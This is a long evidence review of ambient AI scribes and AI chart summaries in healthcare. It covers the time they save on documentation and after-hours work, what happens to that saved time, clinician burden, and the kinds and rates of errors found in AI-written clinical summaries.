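Some reports have given the wrong unit. *Ambient artificial intelligence scribes reduce clinician documentation time by 16 minutes* (Shroff, 2026) gives both figures as minutes per encounter. Saving 16 minutes per encounter would add up to four hours over a day of 15 visits, but adopters spent only about 2.7 hours on documentation per eight scheduled hours before they had a scribe. NEJM Clinician correctly reports that total EHR time fell by about two minutes per hour of clinical care.

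Work outside scheduled hours fell by 3.1 minutes, which was not statistically significant. The plausible range is from a fall of 6.8 minutes to a rise of half a minute. Adopters started with 3.5 hours of such work per eight scheduled hours, so even a fall of 6.8 minutes would be a reduction of only about 3%.

A small reduction is still quite likely. The fall in after-hours work was statistically significant when the researchers left out either Mass General Brigham, which supplied most of the clinicians without a scribe, or the University of California, Davis. It was also significant when they used a different statistical method. These checks suggest that the average effect is a few minutes, which the main analysis was not quite precise enough to distinguish from zero.

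The average also hides differences between groups.

| Clinicians with a scribe | Change in documentation (minutes) | Change in after-hours work (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| All adopters | −16.0 | −3.1 (not significant) |
| Attending (fully trained) physicians | −13.3 | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Advanced practice practitioners | −27.6 | −19.7 |
| Residents | −94.4 | −89.9 |
| Women | −19.9 | −6.2 |
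| Men | −10.8 | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Used the scribe in at least half of visits | −27.3 | −5.5 (not significant) |

All figures are per eight scheduled hours. The difference for residents is very large, but only 37 residents had a scribe. They saw about nine patients a week, so converting their time to eight scheduled hours magnifies the difference. The result for nurse practitioners and physician assistants is more useful, because 198 of them had a scribe and a 20-minute difference is enough to notice. Most adopters were attending physicians, whose after-hours work did not change.

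### Studies that found shorter evenings

At Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, 66 primary care clinicians joined a programme in which an AI scribe drafted each note and a remote human scribe reviewed it, finished it and entered it in the EHR. I.M. Matters' *Ambient documentation appears to reduce clinician workload* (2025) reports that after-hours work was 32.1% above its starting level on day 10 and 41.7% below it by day 50. The odds that a note would still be open after two business days fell by about two thirds.

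The human scribe may account for part of this, because a person who finishes the note does work that clinicians with an AI scribe still have to do. In an emergency department pilot listed in *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, physicians spent 1.8 minutes on an adult patient's note with a human scribe and 4.3 minutes with an AI scribe.

A later comparison from the same Boston group complicates this explanation. *Comparative effectiveness of ambient documentation tools in primary care* (Moura, Mishuris and colleagues, 2026) followed 150 primary care clinicians who used one of three tools. Those with a human-assisted tool, probably the same one, did 0.022 hours (just over a minute) more after-hours work a day than those with DAX. They also completed fewer notes within two days. Remote scribes usually took several hours to return a note, while DAX drafted one almost immediately.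 The analysis only compared the tools with each other, so both may still have reduced after-hours work compared with having none. But it suggests that most of the benefit in Boston didn't depend on a human scribe.

*Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health* (Bruce, 2026) also reports that an AI scribe reduced pajama time, or after-hours charting, by up to 16.6% at the Philadelphia health system. "Up to" normally refers to the best result in any group, so the average reduction was probably smaller. Advanced practice practitioners saved 2.5 times as much time per day as physicians, a pattern similar to that in the five-centre study.

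At Providence, a health system based in Washington state, after-hours documentation declined gradually after clinicians got an AI scribe, rather than falling at once. The researchers' explanation, reported in AONL's *Study analyzes impact of Providence's ambient AI*, is that clinicians at first checked the notes in the evening and did this less once they were used to the tool. Lead author Robyn Husa said in a Providence statement that time spent in notes fell sooner.

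Other studies have also found reductions in after-hours charting. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* cites a 63-week evaluation at the Permanente Medical Group, which found less pajama time, and a primary care study, which found a 30% reduction in after-hours EHR time. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, clinicians at several centres spent less time on after-hours documentation after 30 days with a scribe, but the study had no control group.

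### Why the results disagree

| Study | What it counted as after-hours work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin trial | EHR work outside working hours | 30 minutes a day less, but not significant without the longest days |
| Duke trial | Pajama time | No meaningful difference |
| Five-centre study | EHR use outside scheduled hours and on days without appointments | 3.1 minutes less per eight scheduled hours, not significant |
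| Early DAX study | After-hours EHR time | Significant rise |
| Boston hybrid programme | EHR use from 5:30 p.m. to 7 a.m., at weekends and on holidays | 41.7% less by day 50 |
| Jefferson Health | Pajama time | Up to 16.6% less |
| Providence | Minutes of documentation after hours | No immediate change, then a gradual fall |

Percentages make some of these results look further apart than they are. In Moura and colleagues' later study, clinicians averaged 0.15 hours (nine minutes) of after-hours EHR work a day before they used the human-assisted tool. If clinicians in the hybrid programme started at a similar level, a 41.7% reduction would have saved them less than four minutes a day. Their starting level was probably higher, because the first study also counted weekends. Even if they started at 18 minutes a day, they would have saved less than eight.

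The five-centre study measures a much larger total because it counts everything done outside appointments, including afternoon desk work. Notes moved from the evening to the late afternoon no longer count as pajama time, but they usually still count towards this total. This could explain why Boston and Jefferson found a fall and the five-centre study did not. It can't explain the result at Duke, which also measured pajama time.

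Control groups matter at least as much as definitions. In the five-centre study's unadjusted figures, adopters' after-hours work fell by about 14 minutes per eight scheduled hours after their institutions introduced scribes. The fall was only 3.1 minutes after the researchers adjusted for the number of visits, trends over time and lasting differences between clinicians. The comparison is rough because the unadjusted figures define the "after" period more loosely, but it suggests that a simple before-and-after study could have reported a much larger fall from the same clinics.

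Volunteers may also differ from their colleagues. Only 36% of the eligible Boston clinicians joined the hybrid programme. They were responsible for more patients than those who didn't join (an average of 691 versus 544), and more of them were women (73% versus 61%). In the five-centre study, women's after-hours work fell and men's did not, so Boston's volunteers may have been the people most likely to benefit. However, the fall among women in that study was less than 3% of their starting level, far below 42%.

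Clinicians may also volunteer when their after-hours work is heaviest, and for some it would have eased without help. Mass General Brigham's *Hybrid Ambient Documentation Decreases After-Hours Work, Note Delays for Physicians* acknowledges the selection problem and adds that the study did not account for individual schedules. A clinician who runs a regular evening clinic would have appeared to be working after hours.

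Four of the five institutions in Rotenstein and colleagues' study also let clinicians choose whether to have a scribe. Comparing each clinician with her own earlier record removes stable differences, such as a habit of writing long notes, but not the effect of something that changed when she signed up, such as a new job role or a growing backlog.

Clinicians who use the scribe more often save more time on documentation. Only 32% of adopters in the five-centre study used it in at least half of their visits, but they saved almost three times as much time as the others. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* cites a similar pattern, in which each 10-percentage-point increase in use was associated with about 30 seconds less documentation per scheduled hour. If more use caused the saving, going from 30% of visits to all of them would save another 28 minutes over eight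 scheduled hours. However, clinicians probably already use the scribe where it works best, so using it in the remaining visits might save less time.

Scribes saved much less documentation time in clinics than in the laboratory, largely because clinicians used them little. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* reported that a scribe cut documentation time by 69.1% in simulated primary care visits. The reduction was about 10% in the five-centre study and in UCLA's Nabla group. But low use doesn't fully explain the weak after-hours results. Frequent users in the five-centre study saved 27 minutes on documentation for every eight scheduled hours, yet their after-hours work fell by only 5.5 minutes, which was not significant.

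The length of follow-up matters because evening work seems to change more slowly than time spent writing notes. Evening work rose before it fell in Boston, and it did not fall right away at Providence. UCLA's two-month trial may have been too short to capture a gradual change. The five-centre study followed some clinicians for more than a year, but its estimates are most reliable for the first five months.

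Logs can also miss work done in another program. Clinicians in Moura and colleagues' study first used Abridge as a separate app, and the EHR did not record any evening editing they did there. This group had the least recorded after-hours work of the three, but some of the difference may be work done in the app.

Clinicians' own reports are more favourable than the measured results, as they were for chart summaries. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most participants reported saving hours of EHR work outside the clinic each week. Epic's logs recorded 13.6 fewer minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week, and that figure includes time during clinic hours. The logs covered only the frequent users, who should have saved the most.

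The studies with the best comparisons suggest that AI scribes modestly reduce after-hours work on average. The reduction may well be close to zero for fully trained physicians, while nurse practitioners and physician assistants seem to benefit more. The Wisconsin trial does not rule out that scribes prevent a few very long evenings, which would matter to the people who have them even if the average barely changed.

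### Timing clinicians directly

Observers can check whether EHR logs have missed a larger time saving. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, Tan (2026) describes a study at Singapore General Hospital in which five trained observers timed nine clinicians over 169 consultations. The clinicians were experienced users of Note Buddy, the hospital's own scribe, and worked with it in some sessions and without it in others. Note Buddy uses OpenAI's GPT-4o and can handle conversations that mix languages, as many do in Singapore.

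Documentation took 4.5 minutes per consultation with the scribe and 5.3 minutes without it. This saving of about 48 seconds is close to the 46 seconds in the early DAX study, so logs are probably a reasonably accurate measure of the writing time scribes save. Clinicians also looked at the patient for 77.1% of the consultation with the scribe, compared with 69.6% without it.

The total time per patient, including preparation and work on the note afterwards, was 13.2 minutes with the scribe and 13.7 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study had only nine clinicians, so it could have missed a small reduction, and it did not measure work they did at home. If each patient takes as long as before, a physician has no obvious extra time during the clinic to clear her inbox, although she may have less left to write at the end.

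*Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found that emergency physicians at Stanford spent 73 fewer seconds per patient on documentation during their shifts when they used an AI scribe, but about nine seconds more after their shifts. They used the scribe for 18.2% of patients, and the researchers adjusted for how ill and complex the patients were.

### Longer notes

Scribes can also make notes longer. *Ambient Listening in Clinical Practice* (2025) found that clinicians spent less time on their notes after they got a scribe, with the largest reduction in the first month, but that the notes became longer. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, November 2026) reported both effects from another study, with a modest time saving.

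Typing takes effort, so clinicians who type their notes have a reason to be brief. A language model can write three paragraphs about a sore knee as easily as one, and somebody then has to decide what to delete. A physician who is already running late may sign the long version. A longer note isn't necessarily worse, since it may record details the physician would have forgotten by 9 p.m.

However, the next clinician has to read the note. Suppose a scribe saves the writer 48 seconds but makes the note long enough to add 12 seconds to each later reading. After four readings, the saving is gone. Some of that reading happens in the evening, when physicians prepare for the next day's visits.

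Most log studies would not detect the extra time colleagues spend reading the notes. Epic's Signal records typing but little quiet reading, so it would show the time saved by the writer but miss most of this extra time. A study would have to follow the readers as well as the writers, preferably with observers like those in Singapore.

AI scribes don't always make notes longer. At Stanford's emergency department, notes written with a scribe were shorter than the others. Emergency physicians may need less detail than a family doctor who will see the patient again, and an earlier analysis of the same department found that they used the scribe mostly for less urgent cases. Where the product allows it, a clinic can also use the scribe's settings or templates to request shorter drafts, which would leave clinicians less to read and delete.

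## What happens to the time AI saves

A physician who saves ten minutes with an AI tool finishes ten minutes earlier only if nothing else fills the time. Most trials timed a single task, such as writing a note or reviewing a chart, so they can't show what clinicians did with the time they saved. The time saved is also easy to overestimate.

### How much time a summary saves

A chart summary saves time only if a clinician opens it, and only if the reading it replaces would have taken longer than reading and checking the summary. Over a day:

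net time saved = summaries offered × share opened × (reading avoided − reading the summary − checking it)

Suppose a physician has 18 visits a day and the EHR offers a summary for each. She opens 14% of them, about the share in the UCLA trial. Each summary she opens saves her 3 minutes of reading old notes, but takes half a minute to read and a minute to check. She saves a net 1.5 minutes per summary, or 3.8 minutes a day. If she opened all 18, she would save 27 minutes.

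The result depends heavily on how long she spends checking.

| Checking time per summary (minutes) | Saved per opened summary (minutes) | Saved per day, 14% opened (minutes) | Saved per day, all opened (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 36 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 3.8 | 27 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 9 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −1.3 | −9 |

An AI summary saves a clinician no time if she spends two and a half minutes checking it. If checking takes longer, she loses time on every summary she opens, and a health system that persuaded clinicians to use the tool more would lengthen their day.

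A summary may spare a physician less than three minutes of reading. Kahl and colleagues cite an analysis of 100 million patient encounters in which clinicians spent more than five minutes reviewing a chart, so a three-minute saving is possible. At NYU, however, chart review averaged 3 minutes 22 seconds, so a summary would have had to replace nearly all of it to save that much. If a summary spares the physician only one minute of reading, she loses half a minute overall each time she opens one.

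The UCLA result suggests that the example is too optimistic. Clinicians there saved roughly eight seconds for each summary they used, compared with 90 seconds in the example. If they also took 90 seconds to read and check each summary, they avoided a little over 90 seconds of other reading. This estimate is rough because the EHR's timer misses much of the reading.

The 27 minutes is also a poor forecast because clinicians probably open summaries for patients they don't know or whose records are long, where a summary saves the most reading. Suppose that for eight of her 18 patients, the physician needs only the last note, and a summary would spare her one minute of reading. Opening those eight summaries would add a net four minutes to her work, reducing her total savings for the day to 11 minutes. She would save 15 minutes by opening only the other ten. A clinician who ignores many summaries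 may therefore be using the tool sensibly.

This could explain part of the fall in use at UCLA, where the share of summaries used roughly halved over the trial, according to Yesil Science. But clinicians may instead have lost interest or stopped trusting the summaries. In the example, halving use would also halve the daily saving.

### How much of the saving falls in the evening

The five-centre study by Rotenstein and colleagues suggests that AI scribes save time mostly during scheduled hours. Total EHR time fell by 13.4 minutes per eight scheduled hours, and after-hours work accounted for 3.1 of those minutes, less than a quarter. Before they had a scribe, the clinicians did 48% of their EHR work outside scheduled hours (3.53 of 7.36 hours), so about half of the saving would have come from after-hours work if it had been spread evenly.

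The share was even smaller among primary care clinicians, at 3.4 of 25.0 minutes, but much larger among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, at 19.7 of 39.3 minutes. These shares are imprecise because the changes in after-hours work for all adopters and for primary care were small enough to be due to chance.

If a quarter of the physician's saving from chart summaries also fell after hours, she would save about one minute in the evening by opening 14% of the summaries and nearly seven by opening all of them. The after-hours share could be quite different for summaries, because they replace reading, whereas scribes replace typing. A physician who prepares for visits the night before would save almost all of the time in the evening, while one who reads each chart just before the visit would save it during the clinic.

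Time saved during the clinic is hard to use for work that would otherwise be done in the evening, because it comes in small pieces. A physician who saves 90 seconds before each of 18 visits saves 27 minutes in total, but never in one block. She can use 90 seconds to catch up if she is running late, or to answer a simple message, but not to work through a complicated test result.

### Where the time can go instead

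The clearest evidence is that clinicians have more visits. In the five-centre study, the extra half a visit a week was a 1.7% increase, although none of the five organisations required clinicians with a scribe to book more. The increase was about one visit a week among clinicians who used the scribe in at least half their visits, and nearly two among nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that some of the extra visits may have filled free time in the schedule.

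Even this small increase in visits could cancel out the reduction in after-hours work. The study reports after-hours work per eight scheduled hours, which fell from about 212 minutes to 209. If clinicians' scheduled hours also grew by 1.7%, their total after-hours work each week would have stayed about the same. If they fitted the extra patients into existing clinics, the small reduction could remain. Patients benefit from the extra visits, since half a visit a week for each of the 1,809 clinicians with a scribe adds up to nearly 900 appointments a week.

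Clinicians may also spend the saved time with the patient they are seeing. In the simulated primary care visits in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, documentation took 36.3% of the encounter without a scribe and 11.2% with one. That would free about five minutes in a 20-minute visit, but the encounters did not become significantly shorter. In Singapore, the total time per patient also barely changed, and clinicians with a scribe looked at the patient more. These results are consistent with longer or more attentive conversations, but they don't show how long doctors and patients talked.

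AI summaries of patient-reported data have not yet been shown to lead to longer conversations with patients. One participant in Pakianathan and colleagues' study predicted, "I will spend less time and have more time for the patient", but the study used invented patients, so there were no consultations to time.

Some of the time probably goes to other work in the EHR. In the five-centre study, documentation time fell by 2.6 minutes more than total EHR time. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians spent the difference checking notes, answering messages, handling test results or reading records. They did not measure any of these, and the gap is small enough to be due to chance. Similarly, in the emergency department study, *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, total EHR time fell by 56.6 seconds per patient, 16 seconds less than documentation time during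 the shift. Documentation time after the shift rose by an amount equal to a little over half of that gap.

Some scribes produce longer notes, which could take more time to read later, though this is still conjecture. The extra reading time would also distort the calculation of net time. Suppose a chart takes five minutes to review and a summary saves 1.5 minutes overall, so the physician spends 3.5 minutes on it. If longer notes raise the review time to six minutes and the summary saves her that extra minute too, the saving rises to 2.5 minutes. The tool looks better, but she still spends 3.5 minutes on the chart.

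The idea that faster replies will encourage patients to write more often is also conjecture. It is plausible, because a patient who gets an answer within an hour has less reason to telephone and may ask a second question. If drafts cut the time per message by 10%, an 11% increase in messages would cancel the saving. A trial could test this by giving drafts to some clinics and not others, then counting the messages patients send to each.

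### Why clinicians can feel relief without saving minutes

Clinicians often rate these tools more favorably than the measured times would suggest. According to epocrates, the hospitalists in Stanford's discharge summary pilot described the real gain as mental relief more than faster typing. But TechTarget reports that cognitive load rose for three of the ten who answered the survey.

Relief also didn't match the time saved in UCLA's randomised trial of two scribes. Task load fell slightly more with DAX, which did not significantly reduce documentation time, than with Nabla, which did. The difference between the products may be due to chance, but physicians evidently didn't need a measurable time saving to feel less burdened. In RheumNow's *Modest Benefits with AI Scribes on EHR Documentation* (2026), Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author of the five-centre study, says the modest time reductions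 it found "are unlikely to fully account for changes in burnout" reported elsewhere.

One explanation is that the work takes less mental effort even when it takes as long. A physician who corrects a draft note at 9 p.m. doesn't have to remember what the patient said at 10 a.m. During the visit, she can listen without also composing sentences. If this is right, a study that measures only time will miss the benefit.

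The best summary of the evidence is *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, which reviewed 21 studies of 2,885 health professionals. Thirteen of the studies tested AI scribes. The review combined results only where at least two studies had measured the same thing in a similar way, so each combined result is based on two or three studies.

| Outcome | Studies | Combined result | Plausible range |
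|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 2 | 1.29 standard deviations lower | 0.42 to 2.16 lower |
| Time pressure | 2 | 1.46 standard deviations lower | 0.11 to 2.81 lower |
| Mental demand | 2 | 1.29 standard deviations lower | 3.64 lower to 1.07 higher |
| Documentation time | 2 | 0.24 standard deviations lower | 1.10 lower to 0.61 higher |
| Work exhaustion (0–4 scale) | 3 | 0.35 points lower | 0.12 to 0.58 lower |
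| Burnout | 3 | Odds 53% lower | 14% to 75% lower |

A standard deviation measures how much scores vary from person to person, so a fall of more than one is large. The results fit the idea that scribes make documentation feel easier without making it much faster. But the effort, time pressure and mental demand figures come from the same two before-and-after studies, neither of which had a control group. One took place at Sutter Health, an investor in the company that makes the scribe, and the researchers deliberately recruited clinicians who championed the tool.

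The ranges in the table describe the average effect. The review also gives prediction intervals, which estimate the effect a new clinic might see. For exhaustion, the interval runs from a fall of 1.03 points to a rise of 0.33, and the interval for burnout also includes the possibility of no benefit. One of the three studies behind the exhaustion result, Stanford's pilot, tested drafted replies rather than scribes.

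Clinicians' expectations could produce the same pattern, and could also explain why task load fell among those who rarely used their chart summaries or drafted replies. Holmes and colleagues found that the radiation oncology staff who were most satisfied with their daily summary emails also estimated larger time savings. Saving time may have made them more satisfied, or liking the emails may have led them to give higher estimates.

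Self-selection is another possibility. Volunteers are more likely to enjoy a new tool, and those who dislike it may stop answering surveys. The review describes a study by Jacqueline You and colleagues that enrolled 1,430 clinicians, but its finding that burnout fell from 50.6% to 29.4% in 42 days comes from the 265 at one health system who completed both surveys. Another study found that frequent users of a scribe felt less detached from their work than infrequent users. The scribe may have caused this, but more engaged clinicians may also be more willing to learn a new tool.

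Self-selection can't explain the whole effect for scribes, because exhaustion also fell in the UCLA and Wisconsin trials, which assigned clinicians or their starting dates at random. Clinicians in those trials might have reported less exhaustion because they expected scribes to help, but enthusiasm for a new tool would probably have faded during the Wisconsin trial's 24 weeks. So some of the relief from scribes is probably real. The case is weaker for chart summaries and drafted replies, which clinicians used much less.

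None of the 21 studies used a validated questionnaire to measure the effort of checking AI output, so they may have missed some effort that moved from writing to checking. Other kinds of AI can add to mental work. When a children's emergency department introduced an AI system that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, task load rose from 43 to 57 out of 100.

### What managers would have to hold fixed

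A clinician gets the saved time only if her employer keeps the number of visits the same. Suppose she saves 27 minutes a day and her manager adds a 20-minute appointment. That leaves seven minutes for the new patient's note, orders, test results and messages. If those take longer, she finishes later than she did before she had the tool.

The time AI saves may go to extra visits even when none are required, since visits rose in the five-centre study without any such requirement. A physician whose pay depends on billable work has a financial reason to offer the free slot to patients herself. She may prefer the extra income to a shorter day, in which case she still benefits from the time saved.

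Rotenstein and colleagues estimate that a scribe brought in another $167 per clinician a month, before subtracting the cost of the scribe. Clinicians either had more visits or billed more of their visits at higher levels of complexity. If the scribe costs more than $167 per clinician a month, a manager has a reason to ask for more visits.

Higher billing could reduce the pressure to add appointments, because the extra revenue can pay for the scribe. *Policy brief*, an article about AI scribes and medical billing, argues that the business case for scribes increasingly rests on revenue from more intensive coding. It quotes an announcement in which Ambience Healthcare, one of the five centres' scribe suppliers, claims that its platform "drives revenue-cycle performance". Insurers and patients then bear the cost, and clinicians may also have to check that each note supports the higher charge.

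Visit numbers are only one part of a physician's workload. A manager could keep them constant and still push work into the evening by assigning the physician more patients, shortening the time allowed for answering messages, or cutting the hours of the nurse who sorts the inbox.

A clinic could also combine the small savings into one block of time. If summaries and scribes together saved 25 minutes a day, the clinic could schedule afternoon appointments slightly closer together and leave the last 25 minutes free for notes and messages. To test this, a health system could give every clinician the same tools, reserve the block for a randomly chosen half of them, and compare how long the two groups work in the evening.

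## Errors in AI summaries and which ones matter

The kind of errors in an AI summary affects how carefully a clinician has to check it more than the number of errors does. Five small mistakes may do no harm, but a summary can be correct in every line and still leave out the reason the patient needs help today.

### Five kinds of error

The table illustrates five kinds of error using the invented patient who measured her blood pressure for two weeks. She stopped taking ramipril, probably on 10 March, and felt tightness in her chest while carrying shopping upstairs on 13 March.

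| Error | Meaning | Example | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The summary leaves out a relevant fact | No mention of her chest | Nobody assesses her before Wednesday |
| Fabrication | Nothing in the source supports the statement | "Denies breathlessness" | The doctor doesn't ask about it |
| Inaccuracy | The source covers the point, but the summary gets it wrong | "Chest tightness when coughing" | The doctor blames the cough |
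| Wrong timing | The event is right, but its date or order is wrong | "Stopped ramipril on 15 March" | Her blood pressure seems to have risen while she was taking the tablets, so the doctor adds a second drug |
| Misplaced emphasis | Every statement is true, but minor ones take up most of the space | Four lines on the cough, then the headache, then her chest | The doctor stops reading too early |

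Researchers classify these errors differently. When a summary described a severely narrowed heart valve as moderately narrowed, Kahl and colleagues counted the error as a hallucination, while this table lists it as an inaccuracy. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, a study in newborn intensive care, used three categories: omissions, unsupported assertions and contradictions. Under that system, a wrong date would count as a contradiction, and misplaced emphasis would not fit any category.

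The prompt can affect whether a summary gets the timing of events right. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write a one-sentence summary of each patient's history and current problem. With their first prompt, the model often presented events from an earlier hospital stay as part of the current visit. They then added three similar cases to the prompt, each with a physician-written summary for the model to imitate.

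Fabricated numbers can be hard to prevent. The developers of a Taiwanese tool for nurses' shift handovers found that their model sometimes produced an average body temperature that nobody had recorded. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* reports that they tightened the prompt and required a nurse to confirm every note, but considered the remaining risk unacceptable. The software now shows the recorded vital signs directly, and the model only summarises text.

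A clinician who doubts a fabricated temperature in a summary can check it against the record, but an omission leaves her no statement to check, so she can find it only by reading the source or asking the patient.

### Why patients' own words are harder to summarise

Most error studies use clinicians' notes, which contain a lot of repetition. *DistillNote* (Boll, Boll and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that more than half of a note's content may be duplicated from elsewhere. If a model overlooks a diagnosis in one note, the next note will probably include it again. The invented patient mentioned her chest only once, between her daughter's house move and the car park, so a model that overlooked it would not find it elsewhere in her account.

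Patients also describe severity loosely. "Cough bad, up three times" could mean a severe cough or an ordinary one in a light sleeper. If a model summarizes this as "severe cough", the doctor can't tell that the patient's words were ambiguous.

Negation causes a different problem. If the patient had written "it's not a pain, just a tight feeling", a model could report that she denies chest pain. That is literally true, but a doctor may take it to mean that her chest is fine. Missing diary entries are ambiguous too. A patient who skips a day may be well, busy or too ill to write, whereas a doctor who listens to a patient's lungs and hears nothing unusual normally writes this down.

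Some patients write in a language their clinic doesn't use, or mix two. In Spain, a woman who says she is *constipada* has a cold, but a careless translation would render the word as "constipated". A current model would probably get this right, though it may do worse with dialect or with words a patient spells by ear.

Other patients write very little. A model can turn "Not great this week" into a sentence as tidy as its summary of a full diary, so the clinician may overlook how little the patient has said. A good summary would make this obvious, for example by stating that the patient gave no details.

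AI scribes seem to have similar trouble with what patients and families say. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025), an analysis of users' feedback, clinicians complained that notes lacked subjective details and information from caregivers. These details may be all a doctor has to go on when the patient is a small child or has dementia.

Patients can also be mistaken. If the woman had written that blood pressure tablets keep working for a month after the last dose, an accurate summary would attribute the claim to her rather than state it as fact. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a health system in New York, built a set of false medical statements to test how often a model passes them on. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* recommends that hospitals and developers use the set as a stress test.

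### What error counts have found

The best-known error rates, from Kornblith (2025), are now mainly of historical interest. The study examined summaries of 100 emergency department visits in San Francisco, written by two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Of GPT-4's summaries, 42% contained a fabrication, 47% omitted something clinically relevant, 10% contained an inaccuracy and 33% had no errors. Only 10% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's summaries had no errors. GPT-4's omissions were mostly in the patient's account of the problem and the physical examination, while fabrications and inaccuracies were most common in the treatment plan.

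Those percentages are the share of summaries with at least one error. Other studies report the share of sentences with errors, which is much lower. Pimenta (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, reported a fabrication rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45% across 450 notes, and these seem to be shares of sentences. If each sentence in a 30-sentence summary had an independent 1.47% chance of being a fabrication, 36% of summaries would contain at least one, so the two studies' fabrication rates are much closer than they look.

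In a more recent evaluation, Bodanki and colleagues at Mount Sinai studied 706 summaries that Epic's software, which hospitals already use, wrote for hospital patients. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), the researchers built an AI checker that split each summary into single statements and looked for fabrications. It flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 statements in 671 summaries. That rate applies to statements rather than whole summaries, and the average summary had about seven flagged statements out of 60.

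Some of the flags were probably false alarms. Physicians agreed with the checker on 286 of 295 statements in a validation test, but the test covered only five summaries. The nine disagreements are also more concerning because the checker, at its usual rate, would flag only about 35 statements in a set that size. When researchers at Duke checked a similar program's flags by hand, only four of 17 were real errors. If the same proportion were real at Mount Sinai, the fabrication rate would be just under 3%, still nearly two fabrications per summary.

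The Mount Sinai figure also doesn't measure omissions, which may be the larger problem. The tool drew on an average of 5.8% of each patient's available notes. Hospital notes repeat so much that Yesil Science is too harsh in calling this cherry-picking, but a model can't report a fact that appears only in a note it never received. The tool was also inconsistent when it summarised the same case twice. The two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs, so two doctors who request a summary of the same patient may read different facts.

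Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, looked for omissions in summaries of 25 hospital stays written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They trained a program on 3,500 other admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a clinician would include in a summary. A language model then checked whether Gemini's summary covered the highest-ranked sentences. Two clinicians reviewed the ten most likely omissions for each stay. In 24 of the 25 stays, the clinicians agreed that at least one was a clinically meaningful omission.

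The two clinicians often disagreed about which omissions mattered. Both confirmed 71 of the 250 candidates, and another 70 had the support of only one of them. The true number of omissions could be higher, since nobody read the whole record, which averaged about 580 sentences per stay. It could also be lower, because Lin and colleagues didn't include any decoys, such as facts the summary did contain, so they couldn't tell how readily the reviewers would have confirmed false omissions.

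The program screened summaries in under 20 seconds each, for at most 13 cents each, so a hospital could run it on every summary. The same method would be difficult to use on patients' diaries because it learns from summaries that clinicians have already written. Hospitals have decades of discharge summaries, but clinics have no comparable archive of diaries with a doctor's summary of each.

The omission rate also depends on how short a summary is relative to its source. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, had Meta's Llama 3.3 summarise five kinds of medical text and GPT-5 label the errors. Fabrications made up between 4.4% and 8.5% of summary sentences. GPT-5 labelled 9.3% of source sentences as important omissions for radiology reports, where the summary was more than half as long as the source, and 61.0% for discharge summaries a tenth as long as the source. No summary that short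 could include all those sentences, so most of the labelled omissions must be facts that a doctor could safely leave for later.

### Comparisons with summaries that clinicians wrote

Clinicians make mistakes too, so a hospital often needs to know whether an AI summary is worse than the one it would replace. In four studies, clinicians judged AI summaries and clinicians' own without knowing which was which. Two of these are Shemtob and colleagues' test on invented British records and Golchini and colleagues' emergency department study. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) tested Epic's tool in Dutch at the university hospital in Groningen. The newest study, from Stony Brook University in New York, covers long hospital stays and is described in *Study*, a Newsday report (Spangler, 2026).

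| Study | Summaries compared | Model | Overall judgement | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shemtob and colleagues | 70 pairs, invented primary care records | GPT-4 | Clinicians' slightly better (7.39 and 7.00 out of 10) | Fewer with AI |
| Mehri and colleagues | 292 pairs, hospital stays | GPT-4o | Equal (median 14 out of 15 for both) | AI less complete |
| Golchini and colleagues | 99 pairs, one sentence each | GPT-4o | Reviewers preferred AI in 50, physicians' in 38, neither in 11 | AI more complete |
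| Stony Brook (Spangler) | 60 pairs, long hospital stays | GPT-5.2 | Reviewers preferred AI 95% of the time | Fewer with AI |

The Stony Brook result is the most favourable to AI and comes from the newest model. Long stays also suit a model particularly well, because it can process all the notes, while a tired physician may have weeks of them to read. Reviewers found fewer clinically relevant omissions in the AI summaries than in the physicians' summaries, but no significant difference in the likelihood or potential severity of harm.

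In Groningen, the AI and physician summaries scored equally, but the reviewers trusted the AI summaries less. Both reviewers said they would trust the physician's summary for routine use in 95.5% of cases, and the AI summary in 85.3%. In nine cases, neither reviewer trusted the AI summary. The total score was the sum of scores for completeness, correctness and conciseness, and the AI summaries lost points for completeness but gained them for conciseness. On such a scale, a summary that left out the invented patient's chest tightness would lose points for completeness but might gain some for conciseness.

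In the emergency department study, the AI sentences scored 4.18 out of 5 for accuracy and the physicians' sentences scored 3.40. Reviewers' preference for the AI sentences was less certain. When ties are excluded, they chose the AI sentence 56.8% of the time, with a plausible range of 46% to 67%, so they may have had no real preference. Only one reviewer judged each pair.

The comparison may also have been unfair to the physicians. The reviewers judged both sentences against the notes given to the model. The physician had met the patient and could mention something that wasn't in those notes, which a reviewer might mark as wrong. Golchini and colleagues tried to limit this by excluding 12 cases in which the physician's sentence gave a different main complaint from the one the model received.

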